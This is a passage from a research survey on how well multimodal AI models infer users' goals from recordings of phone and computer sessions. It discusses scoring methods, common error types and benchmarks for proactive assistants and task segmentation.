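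The researchers also suggest that noise explains most of the gap between the two datasets. With the experts' goals, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.724 on AndroidControl, almost the same as its 0.730 on Mind2Web. The small model with a single prompt also scored nearly the same on both, at 0.652 and 0.659. But the two-stage method still scored about 0.05 lower on AndroidControl, so noise may not be the only cause. Because the experts worked from the recordings, the rise in scores probably overstates the effect of outright errors in the dataset.

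### Why match rates and F1 can't be compared

Gemini 1.5 Pro had a match rate of 58% on web recordings in 2024 and an F1 of 0.730 on the same dataset in 2025. Match rate counts only whole answers, while F1 includes partial credit, and neither can be converted into the other, so these scores don't show whether the model improved.

Suppose two models each describe ten recordings, and every reference and answer has five facts. The first model gets four facts right and one wrong every time. Its F1 is 0.80, but its match rate is 0% if each wrong fact changes the goal. The second model gets six answers completely right and four completely wrong, so its F1 is 0.60 and its match rate is 60%. The second model would be safer for an assistant that books things for people, provided someone could spot the four wrong answers. The first might be more useful for a searchable history of what someone did on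 a computer.

Cohen and colleagues also used an improved version of the 2024 prompt and a different selection of web recordings, and their test sets still contained some faulty examples.

### What about models from 2026?

No one appears to have published scores on this exact test for models released in 2026, including the current Claude, GPT and Gemini generations. Cohen and colleagues described their work on Google's research blog in January 2026, but the results were still for Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2. Yan and colleagues published a new benchmark in August 2026, but each test item contained five goals in a row instead of one. The commercial models they tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

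The older scores therefore reflect what models could do in 2024, not today's limit. Progress on the reverse task, carrying out an instruction on a computer, has been very fast. Pillai and colleagues track it on OSWorld, a set of 369 desktop tasks. In the original 2024 evaluation, the best model completed 12% of them and people completed 72%. By July 2026, the best agents completed more than 85% of a revised version. Inferring a goal and carrying out an instruction both require a model to understand what is on a screen and how an action changes it, so current models are very likely better at inferring goals too, though how much better is unknown.

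The closest published result is consistent with this. In March 2026, Chai and colleagues reported F1 scores of 0.84 for GPT-5.2 and 0.76 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on recordings without idle browsing. However, the task was to predict what the user would want next, and they calculated F1 over whole goals instead of single facts.

There is also some evidence that recent models still have trouble following a session. Pillai and colleagues took three screenshots from a desktop recording, shuffled them and asked models to put them in order. The best model got the whole order right 65% of the time, compared with at most one time in six for random guessing. Models often repeated the order they were given. Human reviewers had kept only sets with one defensible order, so the mistakes weren't due to ambiguous questions.

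That test is harder than goal inference in one way, because a model given a recording has the screens in order. The three screenshots could also be minutes apart, with many actions in between. But a model that can't tell whether the user edited a document before or after saving it may also misidentify why the user opened it.

### What short, successful tasks leave out

The tasks behind these scores average fewer than eight steps. Ordinary phone tasks are somewhat longer, at about 10 actions each in the part of the dataset that Yan and colleagues drew from real users (134,542 actions for 13,149 goals). Work on a computer can take far longer, and success on short tasks is a poor guide to success on long ones. OSWorld 2.0 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours, and Pillai and colleagues put the best agent's completion rate on them at 20.6% in July 2026. That rate measures carrying out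 tasks, and no comparable test exists for naming the goal of a session that long, where an important detail might appear once in the first ten minutes.

The tasks were also meant to end in success, and a successful task often ends on a screen that sums it up. In the dinner example, the final screen lists the restaurant, day, time and number of guests, so a model could copy most of the goal from it. Someone who gives up after finding no free tables on Friday leaves no such screen. An assistant could be especially useful to that person, but these scores don't show whether it could infer their goal.

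Every Mind2Web task also stays on one website. People planning a trip may compare fares on two airline sites, check a calendar and then look at hotels, so their activity on any one site would show only part of the plan. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier tests as too simple, but only 5 of the 30 recordings their experts rated involved switching between apps.

The studies also leave gaps in the users and software they cover. Both Google studies used mostly English-language tasks from the United States, on Android and the web, with none from Windows or iOS. Berkovitch and colleagues expect recordings of people who are less comfortable with computers to contain more wrong turns. They also point out that users may start with a vague goal and refine it as they go. Such a recording may not have one correct answer, because the goal changed along the way.

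## What do models get wrong?

When a model gets a goal wrong, it usually names roughly the right task but leaves out a detail, adds one that doesn't belong or describes the task too vaguely. Less often, it names a different task. The best evidence comes from three groups that examined wrong answers by hand. Berkovitch and colleagues studied models from 2024, and Cohen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues published their analyses in 2025.

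### Missing details

When a model leaves out a detail, it is often the one that identifies what the user wanted. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user searched for a computer brand in a shopping app and filtered the results to prices between 500 and 900. The model gave the goal as "Obtain information related to laptops", which is true but omits the brand and price range. The researchers found that even large models tended to overlook numerical filters like the price range.

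In another of their recordings, a user looked at a concert in Hangzhou by a performer called Leon. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model built to operate apps, wrote that the user wanted tickets for a Hangzhou concert but left out the performer and the date. Doubao-1.5-vision-pro also left out the date but named Leon. The researchers accepted that answer because Leon had only one concert in the city, so the name was enough to identify it.

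Training can make a model include more of such details. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-VL-2B missed that a user ordering bubble tea wanted it iced, with 30% sugar. Afterwards, it included both. Yang and colleagues based 80% of the training reward on similarity to the reference and 20% on form, including whether the answer contained numbers and place names. The form score doesn't check whether a number is correct, so giving it too much weight could teach a model to make numbers up.

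### The wrong goal

Sometimes a model mistakes one step for the purpose of the whole session. On Android shopping tasks, GPT-4 gave goals such as logging into an account or declining the insurance plan offered with a purchase. The user may well have declined the insurance, but that wouldn't be why they opened the app. In their prompt, Berkovitch and colleagues told the models to ignore pop-ups and default dialogs, but that instruction alone didn't prevent the mistake.

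A model can also rely too heavily on the last screen. After reading about Leon's concert, the user in the Hangzhou recording returned to the ticketing app's home page, which happened to show a concert by another performer, JVKE. A small Google model, gemma-3n-E4B, got the city and the kind of event right but wrongly concluded that the user wanted to buy tickets for JVKE.

Other answers describe the user's steps instead of the goal. For the same recording, MiniCPM-V 4.5 gave the intent as finding and buying tickets, understanding the performance details and reviews, and completing the purchase. The user looked at the details and reviews while making a decision. GPT-4 often wrote goals as navigation steps, and about 12% of its roughly 1,000 answers on the web test set began with "Navigate".

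That percentage measures how answers are phrased, so it shouldn't be read as an error rate. An answer like "Navigate to the booking page and reserve a table at Hana Sushi for Friday" still contains the goal, and the human raters were told to ignore navigation details. The count also misses any procedure that begins with another verb, such as "open" or "go to".

### Details that don't belong

A model receives the whole recording before it writes the goal, so it can include details the user learned only during the task. Berkovitch and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to read recent news about Apple stock and clicks on an article. The model may write "Read the article 'X' about Apple stock", although the user probably didn't know that the article existed. Both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes made this mistake. In one shopping task, Gemini copied a headset's full product title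 into the goal, including five compatible systems and the colours. It also named the shop, against the prompt's instructions.

Models sometimes misread the screen. Many apps show a suggestion in grey text in an empty search box, and Yang and colleagues found that both large and small models mistook this text for something the user had typed. If a booking app suggested "pizza" in its search box, a model could conclude that the user was looking for pizza. The researchers' prompt contains a long warning about grey text, with advice on how to recognise it.

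Switches cause a similar problem. On Android settings tasks, the models in the 2024 study often confused the order of events and got the final state wrong, so they could report that the user wanted to turn a setting on when the goal was to turn it off. An agent that acted on that mistake would undo what the user had just done.

Models sometimes invent details that have no source on the screen. Cohen and colleagues describe answers that falsely stated that the user had selected a particular item. A reader can't tell an invented item from a misread one by the answer alone, but the remedies differ. A clearer image might correct a misreading, while an invention is more likely to come from how developers trained or prompted the model.

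### How GPT-4 and Gemini differed

For the web tasks, Berkovitch and colleagues inspected 30 answers that didn't match the reference and found that more than 20% of the errors involved a misread intent, often because the description was broad and lacked crucial details. If the percentage refers to all 30 answers, it means at least seven, and seven out of 30 is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 42%. The researchers give the figure while describing GPT-4's errors, so it may apply only to GPT-4.

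GPT-4 typically erred by being too broad. Gemini usually captured the main point of the task but got details wrong, such as dates, numbers or locations. This is consistent with the human ratings, in which GPT-4 had almost twice as many partial matches as Gemini on the web.

A person can often see from the text alone that a goal such as "reserve a truck" is too vague to act on. A wrong date in an otherwise complete goal is harder to spot, because the reader has to compare it with the recording.

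Vague and incomplete answers also dominate the problems that Yang and colleagues counted in their stated goals and summaries of what users did.

| Problem | Count |
|---|---|
| Missing information about the user's actions | 8 |
| Incomplete or vague intent | 8 |
| Key information not specific enough | 3 |
| Incorrect information about the user's actions | 2 |
| Problem caused by image compression | 1 |

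In 19 of the 22 problems, the model said too little. The first three categories overlap, so another reader might have divided those 19 differently. Only two problems involved something false. Yan and colleagues saw the same pattern in their lowest-scoring answers. Their data and Yang and colleagues' data come from ordinary phone apps, where a goal often includes a filter or an option that takes one tap to set.

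### Where the errors enter

When a model infers the goal from a single prompt, it is hard to tell where a mistake began. The two-stage method of Cohen and colleagues produces a written summary of each step, so the researchers could check the summaries against the screen and the goal against the summaries. They did this by hand for 20 examples. The error counts add up to more than 20 because some examples had more than one kind of error.

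| Error | Where it arose | Examples affected |
|---|---|---|
| Misread screen or action | Step summaries | 6 |
| Important detail missing from the summaries | Step summaries | 6 |
| Detail in the summaries but missing from the goal | Final step | 8 |
| Invented detail | Either stage | 4 |
| Correct but excessive detail | Either stage | 0 |
| Mistake in the scoring | Scoring | 1 |

One of the details missing from the summaries was the destination on a travel site, which the second model could not recover. The most common type of error, though, was the second model leaving out details it had received.

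The researchers conclude that most of the problems arise in the summaries. Misreadings and summary omissions make up exactly half of the 24 errors that weren't scoring mistakes, so the counts support this conclusion only if some of the inventions arose in the summaries too. The researchers tried to improve the summaries through distillation (training a model to imitate the output of another, usually stronger, model), but early experiments brought no significant improvement.

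Fine-tuning may have caused some of the omissions in the final step, since recall was higher without it. The model presumably learned to drop some important details along with the irrelevant ones.

Excessive detail is probably absent because the summaries have separate fields for the screen and the action. When the researchers let the first model write freely instead, correct but unnecessary information became a significant problem. In their January 2026 account, Cohen and colleagues add that giving the model a place to speculate makes the rest of its summary more complete, even though the system discards the speculation.

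### Following facts through the two stages

Twenty examples are too few to estimate rates, so Cohen and colleagues also traced errors automatically across the Mind2Web test set. They used BiFact to split the reference, the summaries and the stated goal into single facts. A reference fact missing from the summaries was lost in the first stage, and one that was in the summaries but not in the stated goal was lost in the second. They also checked whether each unsupported fact in the stated goal came from the summaries or first appeared in the second stage.

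The summaries lost 16% of the reference facts, and the final step lost 18% of those that remained. The share that survived both stages was

$$(1 - 0.16) \times (1 - 0.18) = 0.84 \times 0.82 \approx 0.689$$

In the other direction, 8% of the facts in the stated goals were inventions of the final step. Of the rest, 20% were in the summaries but not in the reference. The share that the reference supported was therefore

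$$(1 - 0.08) \times (1 - 0.20) = 0.92 \times 0.80 = 0.736$$

The table gives the same results per 100 facts.

| Starting point | Errors from the summaries | Errors from the final step | Facts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 facts in the references | 16 missing | 15 dropped | 69 |
| 100 facts in the stated goals | 18 unsupported | 8 invented | 74 |

The summaries and the final step lose almost the same number of true facts. Perfect summaries would raise recall to about 0.82 if the final step kept dropping facts at the same rate, while a final step that dropped nothing would raise it to 0.84 with the current summaries. Unsupported facts come mostly from the summaries, but the final step is also partly at fault because it is supposed to filter out what doesn't belong.

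An "unsupported" fact may also be true, because the reference may have left it out. With the experts' references for AndroidControl, the two-stage method's precision rose from 0.639 to 0.714, so about a fifth of the facts that had counted as wrong were acceptable. The share is probably smaller for Mind2Web, whose references are cleaner, but the researchers didn't repeat the test there.

### Why the figures don't add up

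The recall and precision from this tracing should equal the method's overall figures, but both are lower. Cohen and colleagues report an overall recall of 0.746 and precision of 0.814 for the same model on the same dataset, which are 0.057 and 0.078 higher than the tracing results. These gaps are several times the 0.016 by which F1 typically varied between scoring runs.

Reading the percentages differently doesn't help. If the 18% were a share of all the reference facts, recall would fall further, to 0.66, and if the 20% were read the same way, precision would be 0.72.

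More likely, the researchers averaged the results in two ways. Suppose one recording has two reference facts and the model finds both, while another has eight and the model finds four. The average recall per recording is 75%, but the pooled recall is 60%, because the model found six of the ten facts. Pooling gives more weight to long, difficult goals. The paper describes its main scores as pooled, but its reported F1 doesn't match its precision and recall, which suggests that those scores were averaged per recording. The tracing may have used pooled facts instead.

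Lucky guesses could also contribute to the gap in precision. If the summaries omit the party size and the second model writes "for two" anyway, the tracing may count this as an invention even though the final answer agrees with the reference. But for lucky guesses to explain the whole gap, nearly all of the 8% of facts that were invented would have to be correct. That is unlikely, since the manual check found false inventions in four of 20 examples.

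The percentages are still useful for comparing the stages, since both were measured the same way, but they are less reliable as estimates of how often a user would get a wrong or incomplete answer.

### Would better descriptions of each step fix it?

Yan and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the descriptions of the user's actions while using the same model to infer the goals. The scores are cosine similarities.

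| Source of the action descriptions | Similarity to reference descriptions | Similarity of the inferred goals to the users' goals |
|---|---|---|
| Reference descriptions | – | 0.49 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Replacing the best model's descriptions with the reference descriptions raised the final score by only 0.04, so most of the remaining shortfall came from the second step, or from differences in wording and detail that the score penalises. The choice of vision model still mattered. GPT-4o's descriptions led to noticeably worse goals than Qwen-VL-Max's, even though they were almost as close to the reference. They may have left out a few words that the second model needed, such as the name of an item, without lowering the average similarity much.

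These results weaken the case for focusing only on the first stage. But they come from sessions with five goals in a row, and the second model also had to work out where each goal began and ended.

### Is it an error or an ambiguous recording?

A model's answer can differ from the reference answer and still be correct, so identifying errors requires checking the recording. If the user finished the task, the first check is whether the actions in the recording achieve the goal the model gave. For example, if the user switched a setting off and the model gave switching it on as the goal, the model is wrong regardless of the reference answer.

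Leaving out a detail that appears in the reference is an error only if something the user did points to that detail. The laptop shopper set the price filter, so an answer that leaves out the price is wrong. Nothing the user did in the truck recording pointed to 12-inch wheels, so leaving them out shouldn't count as an error.

Extra details in the answer need a different check, because they may be true without being part of the user's goal. If a user types the full name of a headset into the search box, they probably wanted that headset, and an answer that names it would be right. If they search for "gaming headset" and pick the first result, the same answer would be too specific, because they probably didn't have that headset in mind.

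Berkovitch and colleagues give confusing "Watch top rated movie trailer" with "Watch The Dark Knight trailer" as an example of misread intent. Whether the model's answer was reasonable depends on how the user found the trailer. Sorting a list by rating suggests the user wanted the top rated movie, while typing the title suggests they wanted The Dark Knight in particular.

The fulfilment check is unreliable when the user doesn't finish the task. In the concert recording, the user read the ticket-buying guide and went back without buying anything. The recording doesn't fulfil "Book tickets for Leon's concert", but Yang and colleagues judged that answer relatively accurate, and it may well be what the user wanted. "Find out how to buy tickets for Leon's concert" would be safer, because the recording shows the user doing that, but it could miss the larger purpose.

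Asking other people to watch the recording can help settle doubtful cases. If several viewers independently include a detail that the model left out, the model probably made an error, but if they disagree with each other, the recording is probably ambiguous. For example, people were almost always right about the final state of a setting when the goal was specific, so unclear recordings can't explain why the models confused "on" and "off".

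However, even experts disagree about some answers, especially about a user's intent. Yang and colleagues had four experts rate the same summaries and compared their ratings in pairs. The average kappa, a measure of agreement, was about 0.60 for whether the details were accurate and about 0.44 for whether the intent was reasonable. One pair's kappa for intent was 0.27. A count of misread intents is therefore likely to depend more on who does the counting than a count of wrong dates would.

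### Which errors matter most?

How much a mistake matters can depend on the product. For someone searching their past activity for an article they read last week, "Read the article 'X' about Apple stock" is more useful than "Read recent news about Apple stock", even though it is a poor statement of the original goal. A list of navigation steps may also work if it includes the right names. Leaving out names and places is the most serious mistake here because people are likely to search for them.

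To make useful suggestions, a model has to know what the user cares about, which the current screen may not show. Yang and colleagues describe a shopper looking for men's down jackets from one brand, priced up to 1,000 yuan. A model that relied only on the current screen could miss the price limit and suggest reading reviews of the brand's jackets. In a test on 20 recordings, giving the model a series of frames instead of only the last one raised the usefulness score of its suggested actions from 16 to 30 out of 40, and that of its suggested searches from 22 to 39.

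The researchers also found that each extra point for the summary corresponded to about half a point more for the suggestions. This is only a correlation, and a confusing recording could lower both scores. A correct goal doesn't guarantee a useful suggestion. In the main test, experts gave suggested actions 90% of the available points for relevance but 59% for usefulness. One such suggestion was to search for the same jacket in a different shopping app.

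Errors in the inferred goal matter most in automation, because the agent acts on them. If the goal is vague, the agent has to choose details such as the date or product itself, unless it asks the user. An invented or misread detail is worse, since the agent has no reason to ask. Details the user couldn't have known when they started also cause problems if the agent repeats the task later. For example, an agent told to read a specific news article would open that same article a week later, when the news is old.

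Yan and colleagues measured how much wrong goals reduce task completion in a system that predicts what a user will want next and then does it. The best version completed 22.7% of tasks. With the correct goals and the same agent, UI-TARS-7B, it completed 47.6%. Predicting the next goal is harder than identifying the goal of a finished task, so the loss from misreading a finished task would probably be smaller. But agents have become much better at carrying out instructions since UI-TARS-7B, so wrong goals are now a larger share of what can still go wrong.

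Agents can partly reduce these errors by acting only on goals that seem reliable. Yan and colleagues had a model rate its confidence in each predicted goal from 0 to 1 and discarded those below 0.6, which raised the success rate among the rest. Their design also asks the user to confirm a goal before the agent starts. This works well when the goal is plainly wrong, such as declining insurance, but a user in a hurry could still approve a booking with the wrong date.

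### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable error analysis of 2026 models on single finished tasks. Current models probably misread fewer screens, but it's less clear that they add fewer details the user couldn't have known beforehand. That error occurs because the recording shows how the session ended, and a model that reads screens more accurately has more details to choose from.

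Some evidence comes from related tasks. In *GUIDE*, models often missed signs that a user was struggling, and in other recent tests, models invented goals for people who were only browsing. *Omni Demand Understanding*, a September 2026 benchmark, tests whether models can tell what someone wants from scenes with sound and video. In one scene, someone mentions a data analyst's typical day but isn't making a request to the assistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Seed 2.0 Lite and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus all responded that the user wanted an encyclopedia-style breakdown of the analyst's tasks and meetings.

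This is a single example, chosen to illustrate an error, and it involves speech instead of a screen. But all three models described the topic correctly and wrongly assumed that someone wanted something done about it. The tests of finished tasks can't reveal this mistake, because every recording in them has a goal.

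## What happens when a recording mixes several tasks with idle browsing?

When a recording mixes several tasks with idle browsing, recent models still find most of the user's goals, but they also propose many that the user doesn't have. The most direct test is PIRA-Bench, which Chai and colleagues published in March 2026. The best system scored 28.05 out of 100, compared with 90.35 for people.

PIRA-Bench tests whether a model can predict what the user will want next, so a low score doesn't mean that the model can't tell what the user did. But the model still has to work out which screens belong to the same task and which are irrelevant, as would a system that identifies past goals from a recording of an ordinary day.

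### What PIRA-Bench contains

The benchmark has 100 recordings from phones and desktop computers, and many interleave several tasks. In one of the researchers' examples, the user switches between a chat about a weekend meal and some course materials. The model should propose booking the restaurant and adding a calendar event, and offer to summarise the materials.

The researchers inserted screens of idle scrolling, random browsing and aimless app switching into every recording. Some recordings contain only these screens, and the right answer for those is to propose nothing.

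Each recording is paired with three user profiles, for 300 combinations in total. Depending on the case, the profile makes no difference, changes the right suggestion or rules out every suggestion. Three annotators also saw the profile, and the reference answer includes only the goals that at least two of them named.

The final score multiplies two measures. The first is F1 over whole goals, averaged across the recordings that have a goal. The second covers the recordings that have none. If FPS is the average number of goals that a system invents for one of these empty recordings, the measure is

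$$\text{FPS}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{1 + \ln(1 + \text{FPS})}$$

A system that invents nothing gets 1. A system that never suggests anything also gets 1, but its F1 is 0, so its final score is 0.

### A memory for unfinished goals

Chai and colleagues also built a method for this task, called PIRF, that can work with any multimodal model. It processes one screenshot at a time. At each step, the model receives the ten most recent screenshots with its own notes on them, the user's profile and a numbered list of the goals it has found so far, then chooses an operation. An invented session shows how the list changes.

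| Screen | Operation | Goals in memory afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A friend suggests sushi on Friday | Create | Book a sushi restaurant for Friday |
| Statistics lecture notes | Create | Book a sushi restaurant for Friday; summarise the notes |
| A feed of short videos | Idle | No change |
| The chat with the friend again | Resume | No change, but dinner is the current goal |
| The friend proposes 7 pm | Update | Book a sushi restaurant for Friday at 7 pm; summarise the notes |
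| The friend cancels | Delete | Summarise the notes |

At every screenshot, the model checks for goals to delete, whichever other operation it chooses. Without this, abandoned goals would stay on the list and become false suggestions. The model also needs the idle operation, or it would have to connect every screen to some goal.

For comparison, the researchers gave the same models ten screenshots at a time with no memory, and let them answer only after the tenth.

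### How many goals do models invent?

Chai and colleagues report only the normalised measure for empty recordings, which is hard to picture. Solving the formula for FPS turns it back into a number of invented goals:

$$\text{FPS} = e^{\,1/\text{FPS}_{\text{norm}} - 1} - 1$$

GPT-5.2 without the memory method had a normalised score of 0.3131, or about eight invented goals per empty recording. The next table gives all the results from March 2026, with this conversion in the fifth column.

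| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Invented goals per empty recording | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49% | 70% | 0.45 | 1.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 83% | 0.41 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 40% | 69% | 0.47 | 2.3 | 21.2 |
| Seed-1.8 | 44% | 69% | 0.48 | 1.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with memory | 53% | 79% | 0.57 | 2.3 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with memory | 51% | 85% | 0.55 | 2.6 | 24.0 |
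| Qwen3.5-Plus with memory | 42% | 70% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 23.7 |
| Seed-1.8 with memory | 52% | 73% | 0.56 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| People | 99% | 90% | 0.94 | 0.04 | 90.4 |

GPT-5.2 found nearly as many of the real goals as people did. But an assistant that interrupts someone eight times while they are only scrolling would be unusable, and even the best system would interrupt them once or twice. People invented about one goal for every 25 recordings that contained no goal.

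The memory method helped GPT-5.2 most, cutting its invented goals from 8.0 to 2.6, but it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.8 to 2.3. This may be because the model has to make a decision at every screenshot instead of every tenth, which gives it more chances to create a goal. Gemini's final score still went up because its gain in F1 outweighed the extra invented goals. The operations weren't tested separately, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the memory, the deletions or the more frequent decisions.

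The final score also adds fairly little penalty for systems that interrupt a lot. The first invented goal lowers the normalised measure from 1 to 0.59, but going from two to eight lowers it only from 0.48 to 0.31. Chai and colleagues chose the logarithm because they expect each further error to bother people less. That may be true of the ninth false suggestion compared with the eighth, but most people would surely notice the difference between two and eight.

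### What idle screens do to precision

To measure the effect of the idle screens, the researchers removed them from the recordings that had goals and ran the memory method again.

| Model | Precision, clean | Precision, with idle screens | Recall, clean | Recall, with idle screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 51% | 84% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 53% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 82% | 42% | 73% | 70% |
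| Seed-1.8 | 83% | 52% | 72% | 73% |

About one in 13 of GPT-5.2's suggestions was wrong on the clean recordings, compared with about half on the recordings with idle screens. The recordings were otherwise the same, which is good evidence that the idle screens caused the increase. Recall hardly changed, so the models could still find the real goals.

Chai and colleagues think that models faced with a cluttered recording lower their threshold for making a suggestion, to avoid missing anything. But the results could also occur with a fixed threshold, because every extra screen is another chance to invent a goal, so a longer recording would produce more false suggestions. A developer might be able to correct a shifting threshold with a stricter prompt, but if the threshold is fixed, the model has to get better at recognising screens that don't indicate a goal.

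### Do the references favour people?

The reference goals probably favour people over models somewhat, because each one occurred to at least two annotators and another person is likely to think of the same ones. Suppose a model sees the chat about dinner and offers to look up the last train home. If only one annotator thought of that, it counts as a false suggestion, even if the user would have welcomed it. Chai and colleagues also don't say whether any of the people they tested were annotators too. If so, those people were partly compared with their own answers.

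This can't explain most of the gap, though. GPT-5.2 reached 92% precision on the clean recordings, which used the same kind of references, so its suggestions must be close to what the annotators considered sensible, at least when every screen is relevant. The fall to 51% has to come from the idle screens. A few unusual but welcome suggestions also can't account for the gap on empty recordings, 1.7 invented goals against 0.04.

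A bigger limitation is that nobody consulted the users, so a model could match the references perfectly and still annoy the person whose screen was recorded. The people in the comparison took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.

### Teaching a system to stay silent

Nobody appears to have published later scores on PIRA-Bench itself. Newer projects have worked on false suggestions using other tests.

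One approach is to use a separate, much smaller model to decide whether to interrupt the user. Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Perceive Before Reasoning*, argue that a single model has to compromise between deciding whether to interrupt, which calls for caution, and thinking of a useful suggestion, which calls for a broad search. Their phone assistant starts with a small network that has two channels. One combines a summary of all the screenshots with the user's profile and device state, and the other covers only the last four screenshots. The network estimates the probability that a suggestion is warranted. If the estimate is below a threshold, the assistant makes no suggestion and the large model does not run.

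If the estimate is high enough, the network also picks the five most likely of 14 kinds of need. This cuts the number of phone functions the large model has to consider by about two thirds. The large model can still decide against a suggestion.

On the ProactiveMobile benchmark, this design had a false-suggestion rate of 7.2%, compared with 13.8% for the benchmark's own baseline. It handled 41% of cases correctly, up from 21%, and the expected computation fell by 69%. The small network probably doesn't explain all of the drop in false suggestions, because Ding and colleagues also trained the large model with rewards for staying silent when it should.

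Progress of this kind is easy to miss if F1 is the only measure. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether assistants could tell when one of a user's routines was due, such as ordering coffee in the morning. The assistants received the user's history, the time and the setting, but no screenshots. A suggestion was appropriate on 215 of 315 occasions, so an assistant that always made a suggestion would have a precision of 68%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.81.

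The researchers' own system suggests a routine only if the user has repeated it often enough, at a similar hour and in the same setting. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the underlying model, its published scores imply that it made a suggestion on about 171 of the 215 occasions that called for one and 36 of the 100 that did not. That is far better than making a suggestion every time, but a system that did so would also have an F1 of 0.81. PIRA-Bench avoids this problem by scoring empty recordings separately.

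An assistant can also learn when to step in from which suggestions its user accepts or dismisses. The desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* did this in a week-long study with ten people, and its F1 for this decision rose from 0.20 to 0.52. Dismissals alone could teach such a system never to make suggestions, so it also looks back for times when it may have missed a chance to help, such as when the user repeated the same operation many times or turned to an AI for help.

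### Dividing a session into tasks

To identify the past goals in a long recording, a system has to divide the recording into stretches that each serve one goal. This is called segmentation. Act2Intention, an August 2026 benchmark of phone use by Yan and colleagues, tests whether a model can separate five consecutive goals and describe each one.

The dataset contains 72,511 goals and 705,366 actions in 52 apps, but only 18% of the goals come from the phones of the 90 real participants. For the rest, language models wrote goals to suit a user profile, and an agent carried them out on emulated phones. Another model discarded goals that didn't fit the profile and sessions that didn't appear to succeed. When ten people rated samples for realism on a scale of 1 to 5, real sessions averaged 4.2, synthetic sessions based on real participants' profiles 3.9, and those based on invented profiles 3.6.

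All the test sessions are real. The first test uses the last 20% of the data from 80 participants, whose earlier sessions were available for training. The second uses the other ten participants, to check whether a model can handle new people. However, the training data include synthetic sessions generated from the profiles of all 90 participants, so the models were probably trained on imitations of these ten people's habits.

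A goal counts as correctly segmented only if the model identifies both its first and last actions. Similarity here means the cosine similarity between the model's description and the user's own statement.

| Model | Correct segments, familiar people | Similarity, familiar people | Correct segments, new people | Similarity, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.6% | 0.32 | 68.8% | 0.31 |
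| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 0.24 | 10.1% | 0.21 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 0.49 | 92.5% | 0.45 |
| Deepseek-7B, fine-tuned | 100% | 0.50 | 88.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 97.3% | 0.47 | 84.6% | 0.32 |

The other commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, segmented only 16% to 24% of goals correctly. A larger model didn't help by itself, since Qwen-2.5-72B segmented 5% correctly without fine-tuning.

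Models learned to find the boundaries between goals much more easily than to describe the goals themselves. Two fine-tuned models made no segmentation errors with familiar users, but their descriptions reached a similarity of only about 0.5. Qwen-2.5-7B, trained only on sessions from invented profiles, segmented 95.7% of goals correctly, but its descriptions scored just 0.35. It apparently learned from the synthetic data where goals start and end, but not how real users describe them.

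Some of what the models learned about descriptions was also specific to the people they were trained on. When tested on new people, the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.32 for similarity, barely above the 0.28 it scored on the same test without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned Qwen kept most of its gain.

Accuracy also fell on longer sessions. The models trained on five goals at a time were at least 95% accurate on sessions with one to five goals, but about 92% accurate on sessions with ten. In normal use, the system would avoid very long inputs by waiting until it had 70 new actions and then grouping them. It would save every group except the last, which the user might not have finished, and carry that group's actions over to the next batch. At about ten actions per goal, it would name most goals well after the user had moved on, so it would suit a history of someone's activity better than an assistant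 that offers help during a task.

### Do app switches give the boundaries away?

The 100% segmentation scores probably depend a lot on how the participants' phones recorded the data. The recorder assigned every action to the statement that the participant had written at the last app switch, so the boundaries in the real data coincide exactly with the app switches.

Every action description starts with the app's name, so the model doesn't have to work out which app is on the screen. A program that just started a new goal whenever the name changed should get almost every boundary right. Yan and colleagues don't report such a baseline, so the perfect scores can't show that the models recognise a change of purpose.

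The lower scores with new people suggest that the models didn't fully learn the rule, since it should work equally well for everyone. They may have relied partly on the apps and habits in their training data. Some errors may also be counting mistakes, because the model has to list the number of every action in each group.

The recording method also makes the models without fine-tuning look worse than they are. Their prompt listed the user's intent, the application and the timing as things to consider, but it didn't include the rule that every app switch starts a new goal. Most people would say that someone who copies an address from a chat into a map app has one goal, but the data contain two. A model that treats them as one gets both wrong, because it misses the end of the first and the start of the second. The opposite problem occurs when someone orders a coffee and then looks up last month's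 receipt in the same app, which the recorder would treat as one goal. GPT-4o's score of 20% therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood four out of five goals.

The rule would be of little use on a desktop computer, where people do many tasks in one browser and a single task can involve several programs. It also can't connect the two halves of a task the user interrupted. Act2Intention doesn't test this because it treats each goal as one unbroken stretch of actions.

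### Separating tasks that share an app

In *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces*, also published in August 2026, Jiang, Wang and colleagues describe a test without this shortcut. They started with 38 recordings of people doing work such as data analysis, writing and design. The recordings average 68 minutes, and each covers one task and includes a log of the mouse and keyboard. The researchers used them to make 126 mixed sessions. For each session, they chose two to 15 tasks, cut a recording of each task into two to four pieces, and shuffled the pieces.

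App names are little help in telling tasks apart. In 97% of pairs of tasks within a session, the two tasks share at least one app. Excluding browsers and system tools, the figure is still 70%.

Their system, which uses GPT-5.4, compares the screens before and after each click or keystroke to describe what happened. It groups these events into small activities, such as submitting a change to a web page, and adds each activity to the task it resembles most or starts a new task. For every task it keeps a short summary and a list of identifiers, such as file names and web addresses. The identifiers help when the same work continues in a different program. For example, a website under development might appear as a folder of code in one window and as a web address in another.

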